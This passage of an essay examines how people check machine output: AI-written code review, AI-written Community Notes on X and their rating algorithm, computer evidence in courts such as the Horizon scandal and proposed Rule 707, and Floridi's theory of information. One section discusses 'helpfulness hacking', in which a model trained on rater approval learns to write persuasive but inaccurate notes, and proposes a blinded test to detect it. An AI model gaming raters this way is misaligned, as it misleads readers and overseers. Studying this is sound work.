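*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

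At the company, thinner review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. If reviewers had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, reverts should have become more common.

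The merge rate is a poor measure of how well people review, because a reviewer who approved every change unread would have a merge rate of 100%. Reverts are more informative, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and developers often fix a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one. The number of bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

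Flat rates could also have very different explanations. The automated reviewers may catch what people used to catch, human review may never have caught many bugs, or more bugs may be getting through that nobody has found yet. The company could test this the way researchers test judges, with answers known in advance. It could plant bugs in a small sample of pull requests, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before release.

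## Community Notes written by machines and accepted by human raters

Volunteers on the social network X also have more machine-written work to judge than they can get through. They write Community Notes, which are short corrections or explanations for misleading posts, and rate one another's notes. X accepts a note and shows it beneath the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful; no expert has to confirm it. AI programs have also been writing notes since September 2025, but only people may rate them.

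### How ratings decide which notes appear

Raters mark a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). X's software then fits a model to all the ratings at once. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its formula for the rating that user u gives note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u reflects how lenient this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The note's own helpfulness is i_n, which has to reach a threshold.

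The software adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up near each other, without anyone labelling them left-wing or right-wing. The resulting axis closely matches political ideology, as Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

The fit also penalises large numbers. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) gives the penalty weights as 0.15 for i_u and i_n and 0.03 for the positions. Because the penalty on positions is smaller, the model tends to attribute a note's support to shared views where it can, and attributes only the rest to the note itself.

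X's core model has long used a threshold of 0.40 for i_n. Suppose that μ is 0.3, that no rater is unusually lenient or strict, and that left-leaning raters are at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1. Two notes each receive 40 ratings, 30 "helpful" and 10 "not helpful".

| | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Position f_n | Own helpfulness i_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
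| Note A | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | −0.5 | 0.20 | Fails |
| Note B | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 0 | 0.45 | Passes |

For Note A, the model can exactly match the ratings of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, since 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. Another hundred supporters on the left would not change these numbers. Note B has an average rating of 0.75 on both sides, so viewpoint explains none of its ratings, and its score before the penalty is the full difference between 0.75 and 0.3. The penalty lowers that score slightly, to 40 × 0.45 / 40.15, or 0.448. A majority vote would have treated the two notes the same.

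According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X also requires a note's position to be within 0.5 of the midpoint, filters out some raters, and runs separate models for particular topics and groups. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

A single axis may not be enough to describe how raters differ. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings and found a second axis, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also hardly divided raters on the second axis, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most on it. Adding the second axis wouldn't by itself have got these more divisive notes published, because their estimated helpfulness was just as low. But it would show that people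 at one end of the axis supported them, whereas the single-axis model shows only weak appeal.

### How a program earns the right to write

Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, argued in 2025 for letting AI write notes. They held that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, not who drafts it, and that AI could research and draft quickly, while human writers would still be better at breaking news, niche subjects and guessing how readers will take a post. X announced AI note writers that July with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (quoted in The Week, 2025).

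Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the entry test for note-writing programs. X examines a program's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, at least 98 per cent must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find them relevant and free of opinion. None of these tests establishes that a note is true.

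After that, a program's daily allowance of notes depends on its hit rate. This is the difference between the number of its recent notes that X shows and the number that raters reject, divided by the number of notes counted. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

The largest program is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues run as part of X's Community Notes team. It picks posts that seem likely to earn a successful note, and two versions of the AI model Grok research and draft the note. Other models then discard weak drafts, and one of them compares screenshots of the cited pages with the post. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed.

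People can also help write the notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, in which an AI system drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the system revises it for up to two weeks.

### Speed, coverage and acceptance

The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in an early count by the Tow Center, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 the Community Writer alone wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed. They are assessing their own program, but outsiders can check much of this because X publishes the notes and ratings.

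The Community Writer proposed its note first on 60 per cent of the posts where someone else also proposed one, leaving out notes it later deleted. But half the posts in its largest feed were already more than three hours old when they arrived, because X waits for users to question a post before offering it to AI writers. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study in *Nature Communications* that found notes reduce the spread of posts but often arrive after the most viral stage.

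Among posts with a successful note, 42 per cent had no note from a human writer and 30 per cent had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI notes, found them helpful and felt no need to write their own. That may be right for some posts, but people may also have missed the post or given up competing with an AI, and we can't tell which from the absence of a human note.

Studies seem to conflict on whether raters accept AI notes more often than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, reports that X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human notes.

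The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people write about anything they like, including posts few others see. On the same posts, human writers had the advantage of starting earlier, and their notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better, averaging 0.21 for helpfulness compared with 0.18 for the human notes.

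In explaining their scores, raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human ones with good sources and neutral language. But when they criticised a note, they called it incorrect about as often whether a person or the AI had written it (24.0 per cent for AI notes and 22.6 per cent for human ones, not a significant difference). They also said more often that the AI note wasn't needed, frequently because it corrected a joke. So the AI's advantage was in presentation and sourcing, and there is no sign that raters thought it made fewer mistakes.

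Raters can misjudge whether a note contains mistakes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes on Covid-19 and vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. This is good evidence for the system on a contested subject, but the study predates the AI writers. The Community Writer study and Li and Bakker's study measured how raters responded to AI notes, but did not test whether independent experts found the notes true.

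### When agreement and truth come apart

A true note can easily fail to be accepted. Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies election rumours, built her own AI writer and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. She recalls a rumour that officials had rigged the Los Angeles mayoral count against Spencer Pratt. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating the count. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the rumour, and both people and AI programs wrote notes, but none passed. DiResta mentions a study of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries that found the same weakness on polarising subjects and attributed it to the algorithm's design.

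Opponents can also organise against a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day the note had lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals.

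Such a campaign could exploit a weakness in the model. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain that the penalty pulls a new rater's position towards zero, so someone who has just joined to attack a note looks like a neutral judge. They propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings followed the estimated quality of notes and not just their own politics. In their tests, the scores became harder to manipulate and needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here can only mean closeness to the score that many ratings would eventually produce because, as they say, there is no ground truth for note quality.

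A false note could pass if left-leaning and right-leaning raters share the mistake. Suppose both groups believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Ratings of a note that repeated this claim would not split along political lines, so the model would attribute all the note's support to the note itself.

Agreement between raters with opposing partisan views is good evidence that a note is true when partisanship is the main thing that could mislead them, because people with opposite biases seldom make the same partisan mistake. It is much weaker evidence when the raters rely on the same faulty source or are all misled by the same fluent paragraph.

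Defenders can reply that the system was never meant to certify truth. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman, who helped design it, says the team wanted something that people who normally disagree would find helpful. Meta, which now has its own version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, writes in *Community Notes* that it doesn't think it should be the arbiter of truth. A professional fact-checker's correction may be accurate and still fail to reach people who distrust fact-checkers, and DiResta, despite her frustration, accepts that notes have more legitimacy with them.

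This is a reasonable defence of using agreement to decide which notes to publish, but it doesn't show that readers should believe a note because raters agreed on it. A reader can take a visible note as some evidence and then open its source. She can learn almost nothing from the absence of a note, since most proposed notes never collect enough ratings for a verdict either way, but she may still think a post is more accurate because it has no note. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked headlines seem more accurate.

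### Too many notes, and notes written to please

Li and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI writers might overwhelm the raters. R Street counted 31,464 AI notes in the first seven months. Miller and colleagues' figures show that the Community Writer alone submitted notes on about 37,600 posts in four weeks of June 2026. The pool of volunteers has grown far more slowly. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025, later updated) counts 1.41 million people who had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, 10 per cent more than six months earlier. Many of them may no longer be active.

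X tries to use ratings sparingly. The Community Writer used only 22 per cent of all ratings, partly because it deletes some notes after as few as three. This saves volunteers' time, but for those notes a forecast of what raters would decide replaces their decision. A true note that annoys its first few raters may be deleted before anyone else can support it.

The allowance for AI writers creates the same incentive. Under X's rules, a program with a hit rate of 2 per cent may submit about six notes a day. DiResta's program, built for election rumours, began writing about health as well because it needed to increase its output. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the cause of body odour, succeeded, but raters reacted very badly to notes explaining that Covid vaccines are safe. A writer that follows these incentives will avoid the most disputed claims, which are often the ones where a correction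 would matter most.

Training could teach an AI model to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Li and colleagues called this risk "helpfulness hacking" when they proposed rewarding a model for notes with a high predicted i_n. One of the Community Writer's two versions of Grok has since been specially trained on what raters found helpful. If raters reliably spotted errors, this training would also make the notes more accurate. But people in the persuasion experiments barely noticed how many of an AI system's claims were wrong, so training could make a model's notes sound well sourced faster than it improves their accuracy.

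X could test for helpfulness hacking by having the Community Writer submit notes from both versions of Grok on a random 10 per cent of posts. Independent experts could then check each pair without knowing which model wrote which note. If the specially trained version's notes won more approval but contained more factual errors, that would be direct evidence of helpfulness hacking.

### Wikipedia asks for a published source

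Wikipedia is also written by volunteers, but under its verifiability policy they may include a claim only if a reliable published source supports it, however sure they are that it is true. A reader who wants a well-sourced sentence about vaccine safety removed has to challenge the source or how the article uses it, rather than simply rate the sentence unhelpful.

Agreement still matters on Wikipedia, because editors decide by discussion which sources are reliable. But they can often assess a publisher's record and methods without first agreeing on the disputed claim. Wikipedia's sourcing rule also lets in the errors of reputable publications and keeps out true information that none of them has printed. In Li and Bakker's sample, 18.7 per cent of the human notes cited posts on X, which Wikipedia would seldom accept as a source. When an election rumour is an hour old, a post by the official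 involved may be the best evidence available.

The two projects also treat machine-written text differently. Since August 2025, administrators of the English-language Wikipedia have been able to delete an article quickly if it shows clear signs of being unreviewed AI output, such as references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, its editors barred the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, with limited exceptions for copy-editing and translation.

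The stricter rule makes sense for Wikipedia, where most edits appear immediately and a false sentence stays until somebody notices it. X can let machines write notes because it doesn't publish any note until enough people have rated it.

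## Computer evidence in court

A court that accepts a computer's mistake may send an innocent person to prison, and that harm is harder to undo than a mistaken note on X, which raters can later vote down. British courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, after an accounting program called Horizon showed money missing from their branches.

### How Horizon's figures became proof of theft

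In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a program supplied by Fujitsu. It recorded each sale and payment at a branch and calculated how much cash should be there. The sub-postmaster then counted the cash. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually required her to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

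A recount confirmed how much cash a branch had, but it couldn't show whether the sub-postmaster or Horizon was right, because only Horizon's records showed how much there should have been. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 when the screen froze. Each further press of the key made Horizon record the transfer again, four times in all. Its records then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

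In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 from her post office branch in Surrey, although nobody had traced the money to her. The judge had asked the jurors whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of post offices for several years.

Years of use count as a track record only if somebody has independently established which results were right. The Post Office generally treated an unexplained shortfall as the sub-postmaster's responsibility, so it recorded errors made by its Horizon accounting software as other people's mistakes or crimes. If Horizon had made more errors, the Post Office would have concluded that more people were stealing.

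As in breast screening, even a very accurate program can produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. If 10,000 branches balanced their accounts every month and the program wrongly showed a large shortfall once in every 1,000 balances, there would be 120 false shortfalls a year, perhaps more than the number of real thefts.

About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

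In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew about the problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024 with a special law, without waiting for each person to appeal.

### The presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English law once required anyone who used computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Parliament repealed it in a 1999 Act, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

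The Commission reasoned that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch. A business that received another company's computer records often could not vouch for the machine that produced them. The requirement was also easy to meet. In the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working.

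After the repeal, courts relied on a common law presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who blames the computer must first find some evidence that it went wrong.

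For sub-postmasters, most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records. To obtain them, a defence lawyer had to persuade the court that particular records mattered, which is difficult without having seen them. Misra's lawyers asked for more records and complained to the court that they hadn't received enough, but the trial went ahead.

The presumption also does not distinguish between whether a computer is working and whether a particular figure is right. Horizon could process millions of transactions correctly and still record £24,000 that did not exist in Dalmellington.

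Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the sub-postmasters' convictions. Fujitsu employees vouched for Horizon in some trials, and one of them would probably have certified it under section 69. Much of the blame lies with the Post Office, which had a duty to disclose known problems with or without section 69. But the presumption made it easy for the Post Office to say nothing about them, because it had to defend Horizon only when a defendant could raise a specific doubt.

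In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), from a society for technology lawyers, reports that the Horizon convictions had exposed the presumption's limitations. The Law Society's chief executive told the Law Gazette that the presumption had contributed to the miscarriages of justice. The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry's page still showed no outcome, and the government that issued the call had left office.

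### What Rule 707 would require

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal courts already test the reliability of AI when an expert witness relies on it. They might not test it when a witness who isn't an expert reports an AI's output. In an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime.

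When no expert testifies, the court may require only authentication, meaning enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, discusses a case about stolen mail. A woman mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and it led to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by mailing it to her brother. An appeals court held that this was enough for authentication.

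One success by itself is almost no evidence of reliability. By the calculation used earlier for hospitals, Karen can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below 95 per cent. The court's result seems sensible because millions of people use such trackers and would notice if they were usually wrong. A police force's new facial recognition program has not had that kind of public use.

The committee therefore proposed Rule 707 and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same opinion from a witness. The party would have to show that the evidence more likely than not meets four tests. For example, a prosecutor would have to show this to use a facial recognition match between the defendant and a robber on video without calling an expert.

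To meet the helpfulness requirement, the match must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. It could help if the robber's identity is in dispute, but not if the defendant admits he is the person in the video and says he was only a customer.

The requirement of *sufficient facts or data* means that the image must contain enough detail for the program to work with. In its draft explanation, the committee also asks whether the training data represent the population involved. Even with a good program, the closest match will be the wrong person if the culprit isn't in the database being searched. In a lawsuit in St Louis, a man complained that police had arrested him because of a false match from a database made up largely of people of colour with traffic tickets.

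To meet the requirement of reliable principles and methods, the prosecutor must show that the program works, for example with tests of how often it is wrong. A court in New York State rejected an expert's damages calculation partly because he had checked it with Microsoft Copilot and couldn't remember what he had asked. The court put one question of its own to Copilot several times and got different figures.

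Whoever ran the program must have applied it reliably to the case, which means using it properly and under conditions similar to those in which others tested it. A low error rate on passport photographs doesn't show that the program can identify a face in dark footage from a ceiling camera.

### Too strict, too lax or too early

The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, counted three comments that fully supported the rule, 27 that supported it if the committee made changes, and 27 that opposed it. Some opponents thought the rule would keep out good evidence, while others thought it would let in bad evidence.

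Many critics objected to the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, worried that the rule could affect location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Capra replied that the rule covers only output equivalent to an expert's opinion. A dashboard camera's recording of a collision contains no such opinion.

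That reply works for the camera, but other cases are harder. Software estimates a phone's location from radio signals, even though the result looks like a plain record. Judges would have to decide how much inference a record can involve before it counts as an opinion.

Lawyers for Civil Justice also opposed the rule and wanted a presumption that a machine's opinion needs an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union supported the rule but wanted to require an expert every time, because lawyers can't cross-examine documents, which often come from the company that sells the tool. Several individual lawyers feared that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Capra called this a common misconception. He replied that AI evidence is currently easier to admit than comparable expert testimony, and that the rule was meant to close that gap.

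The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to wait and see what problems arise. Waiting avoids adopting a rule that technology soon makes obsolete, but defendants bear the risk in the meantime. The ACLU says police officers already present results from tools they cannot explain.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify its opponent in time for a fair response.

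On 15 October the committee heard from outside specialists. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

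Neither version of the rule would clearly have covered Horizon. The revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas Horizon kept accounts. Capra says the original would have excluded routine compilations of data, but courts convicted people on Horizon's balances because the figures looked routine. A rule limited to AI would miss ordinary software that is just as hard for a defendant to question.

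### Source code or validation studies

Some defendants want to read the code of the program that produced evidence against them, and its makers often answer that published tests are enough. The parties in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, had this dispute over TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA.

Such programs calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the laboratory's data would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person had. A ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the DNA is the suspect's. If 10,000 other people had each seemed as likely as him to be the source before the test, the odds after it would still be ten to one that the DNA isn't his.

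TrueAllele's source code has about 170,000 lines. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered the defence only a closely supervised inspection. It argued that validation studies had shown the program to be reliable, and that reading the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. In 2021 an appeals court ordered the company to give the defence access to the code, with protection for its trade secrets.

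Researchers can learn a good deal about a program from validation studies without seeing its code. Nobody can measure the true likelihood ratio in a laboratory, but researchers can test the program on people known not to have contributed to a mixture. If the program calculates correctly, on average no more than one in x of these people will get a ratio of x or higher. Suppose researchers compare a mixture with the profiles of a million non-contributors, and 50 of them get a ratio of a million or more. At most about one should, so the program is overstating the evidence.

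But a good result on mixtures of two people's DNA doesn't show that the program can handle mixtures from four people, or a sample with much less DNA. The program's makers may also have run the studies themselves. In the committee's papers, the legal scholars Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that independent testing can justify using a system nobody can explain, much as computational reliabilists do for medical AI. They add that AI programs used in the justice system have had little independent testing, partly because companies keep their code secret.

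Reading the code can expose problems that published tests missed. In 2016 a federal judge gave the defence access to the code of FST, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner. The defence's expert found that it sometimes dropped part of the data from its calculation, which the published descriptions did not mention. He didn't have to read every line with equal care to find this, which makes Cybergenetics' estimate of eight and a half years to read its code a less persuasive objection to review.

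Source code is less useful when a program uses machine learning. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, two other scholars in the committee's papers, describe a program that learned to recognise horses from a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. The tag would not appear in the source code, because the program learned the pattern from its training pictures. Someone able to run the program would find the problem by cropping out the corner. Jurs and DeVito conclude that courts should require a transparent method, but their example is at least as good a reason to require access to a working copy.

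A court deciding whether to admit a program's results should give most weight to independent tests on similar cases, since even code without bugs may use a bad statistical model. The defence still needs access to the program to check whether something went wrong in the particular case. It could, for instance, rerun the DNA program assuming four contributors instead of three. The court's order in *Pickett* seems right because it allowed such scrutiny at little risk to the company's secrets.

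The committee takes a similar position in its revised explanation. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but validation studies that show a low error rate can overcome this problem if an expert presents them. Judges should also consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences.

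### Who bears the cost of doubt

A defendant needs a way to challenge computer evidence against her, even if it is probably right. Probable correctness may be enough for a patient to accept a screening result, but it is not enough to convict, and the defendant may know something about the case that the program's makers never considered. She can normally cross-examine a witness, but she can't question software, so she needs records, a copy of the program she can test, or an expert who can answer questions about it.

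The committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because it came from a machine. A warning is unlikely to be enough. Some radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though they knew how to read mammograms, and jurors usually have no independent way to check a DNA ratio.

Any rule also has to settle who loses when nobody can establish whether the output is right. The English presumption puts that risk on the person disputing the computer, while Rule 707 would put it on the party using the evidence. Rule 707's approach is easier to defend in a criminal case, because the prosecution already has to prove guilt, chose to rely on the software, and can usually get the supplier's records more easily than the defendant can.

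Civil cases are harder. An injured worker who relies on a program's analysis of her accident might lose a good claim because she can't afford an expert to defend the analysis. A company could dispute every piece of software just to raise her costs. If the court instead presumed that all software was correct, a company could use its own faulty program against her.

In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a compromise to the Ministry of Justice. A party relying on software would first disclose basic records, such as its known errors and how its makers fix them. The party would have to prove that the software was reliable in the case at hand only if these records gave reason for doubt. Mason, a member of that group, responded to the government's call for evidence with *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

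Disclosing known errors would take little work for most software, since any competent developer keeps a list of them. Fujitsu had one for Horizon, and it became important evidence in the sub-postmasters' civil case. Defendants who had received it years earlier could have compared the listed faults with what had happened at their own branches. This safeguard depends on the other side handing over complete records, which the Post Office failed to do. Judges would have to be willing to exclude a computer's figures when the records behind them are missing.

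## Floridi's account of information and of knowledge made with machines

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, of Yale University, holds that information must be true. Horizon's false shortfalls would not count as information under this definition, although courts treated them as information about missing money. Floridi has built theories of truth and knowledge on the definition, as well as an ethics for people and machines that handle information.

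### Does information have to be true?

Floridi (2011), in *Semantic Information and the Correctness Theory of Truth*, defines semantic information, the kind that is about something, as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. Data are well formed if they follow the rules of a language or code, so a map or a fire alarm can qualify as well as a sentence. He calls data that are well formed and meaningful, but not guaranteed to be true, "content". A chatbot's answer is therefore content, and it is information only if it is true.

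The definition doesn't cover every use of the word. Floridi (2005), in *La Filosofia dell'informazione e i suoi problemi*, separates information about reality from physical signals and from instructions such as those in genes, which are neither true nor false.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected that information can be false, as people assume when they complain of being given false information. He also held that tautologies such as "it will rain or it won't" are information, and that adding "it is true that" to a sentence can tell the hearer something new. Floridi rejects all three claims. He compares false information to a false friend, who is not a friend, and in *From data to semantic information* he calls misinformation "pseudo-information".

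The comparison proves little, because a false belief is still a belief. Floridi's better argument starts from a paradox in an older theory, in which less probable sentences are more informative. One measure of a sentence's information is 1 − P, where P is its probability. A tautology has a probability of 1 and so carries no information, which seems right. But a contradiction has a probability of 0, so it gets the highest possible score. Requiring information to be true rules out contradictions, but so does requiring only that it could be true. The paradox therefore doesn't show that information has to be true.

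Other critics reject more of the theory. Floridi argues that falsehoods bring a loss of information, but *Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis* objects that this argument works only if some information comes in negative amounts. *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information* argues that modern information theory can already account for truth, meaning and knowledge, which would make a separate concept of semantic information unnecessary.

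Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "information". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who doubted that any single concept of information would suit every application, and Floridi agrees with him. Floridi's usage helps people who check machines by giving them separate words for what a system produced and for the part of it that is true, though nobody can identify the true part just by reading the output.

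### Checking whether the beer is in the fridge

Floridi uses the sentence "the beer is in the fridge" to explain what makes information true. He first splits it into a question and an answer, which gives "Where is the beer? In the fridge." He then moves all the content into the question, which gives "Is the beer in the fridge? Yes." The answer now carries at most one bit, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. Whether the original sentence is true then depends on whether "yes" is the correct answer.

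Whether an answer is useful depends on the context and purpose of the question and on its level of abstraction, meaning which features it concerns and in how much detail. "The beer is somewhere" is a useless reply to someone who wants a drink. Dixon (2025), in *Towards informational social epistemology*, repeats another of Floridi's examples, in which a seller gives the price of a used car as 5,000 without naming the currency. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter to a similar mistake, when one team worked in metric units and another in imperial.

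The question and the answer together form a small model of the kitchen. "Yes" is correct if someone upstairs can read this model instead of looking in the fridge and learn the same thing.

To check the sentence, she needs some other access to the fridge, such as opening it. Floridi borrows Wittgenstein's joke that nobody can check a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Asking a chatbot the same question twice has much the same problem, because a mistake it learned in training can appear in both answers.

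This is good advice about checking, but it is less convincing as a definition of truth. A model can stand in for the fridge only if it gets the contents right, which sounds like another way of saying that the model is true. Floridi answers that success in practice makes the difference, as when someone reaches into the fridge and takes out a beer. He also holds that people only ever compare one model with another, such as the sentence with what they see. But the two can agree and both be wrong, for example if someone has refilled the beer bottle with water.

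### How information becomes knowledge

Someone can hold true information without knowing it to be true. In *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, Floridi (2012) imagines an Oracle who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that always gives the right answer. A Scribe writes down the results, such as "Is Germany in Europe? Yes", and has every reason to rely on them. But Floridi holds that the Scribe is informed and does not know, because each entry comes from a separate toss and no entry helps to explain another.

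The Scribe lacks an account, meaning correct answers to the "how come?" questions that a piece of information raises. If the water in a kettle is boiling, the answer can be a purpose (Mary wants tea), a history (she filled the kettle and switched it on) or a mechanism (a current is heating the element). An account can also be a logical proof that derives a theorem from its premises.

Floridi pictures an account as a network in which answers flow from a source, through witnesses, documents or experiments, to the information that needs explaining. The narrowest part of the network limits how many answers get through. Suppose a full account of Julius Caesar's assassination requires ten yes-or-no answers, and the only surviving evidence is two letters. If one letter can answer four of the questions and the other three, the historian can get at most seven answers, however much the eyewitnesses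 knew.

On this theory, a person knows something if four conditions hold:

1. It is information, and therefore true.
2. A network of answers correctly accounts for it.
3. The person holds the information.
4. The person also holds the information that the network accounts for it.

Floridi designed these conditions to avoid a famous problem with defining knowledge as justified true belief. If someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, she has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but she is right only by luck. For Floridi, she is informed of the time but doesn't know it, because no correct account links the hands of a stopped clock to the present hour. He concedes that this leaves a sceptical problem, because she may be unable to tell whether her account is the correct one.

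The Oracle is a harder case than Floridi allows. He says it "seems uncontroversial" that the Scribe lacks knowledge, but a reliabilist, who counts a true belief from a reliable source as knowledge, would say that the Scribe knows a great deal. Everyday speech supports the reliabilist view, since people say a child knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia even if the child can't say how it became the capital.

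Floridi can accommodate the child, because he lets people agree on a minimum set of questions that a knower must be able to answer, as teachers do when they set an exam. An expert who can answer more of them knows the same thing better. This makes the theory more plausible, but whether someone counts as knowing then depends on where people set the minimum, and he gives no general rule for setting it.

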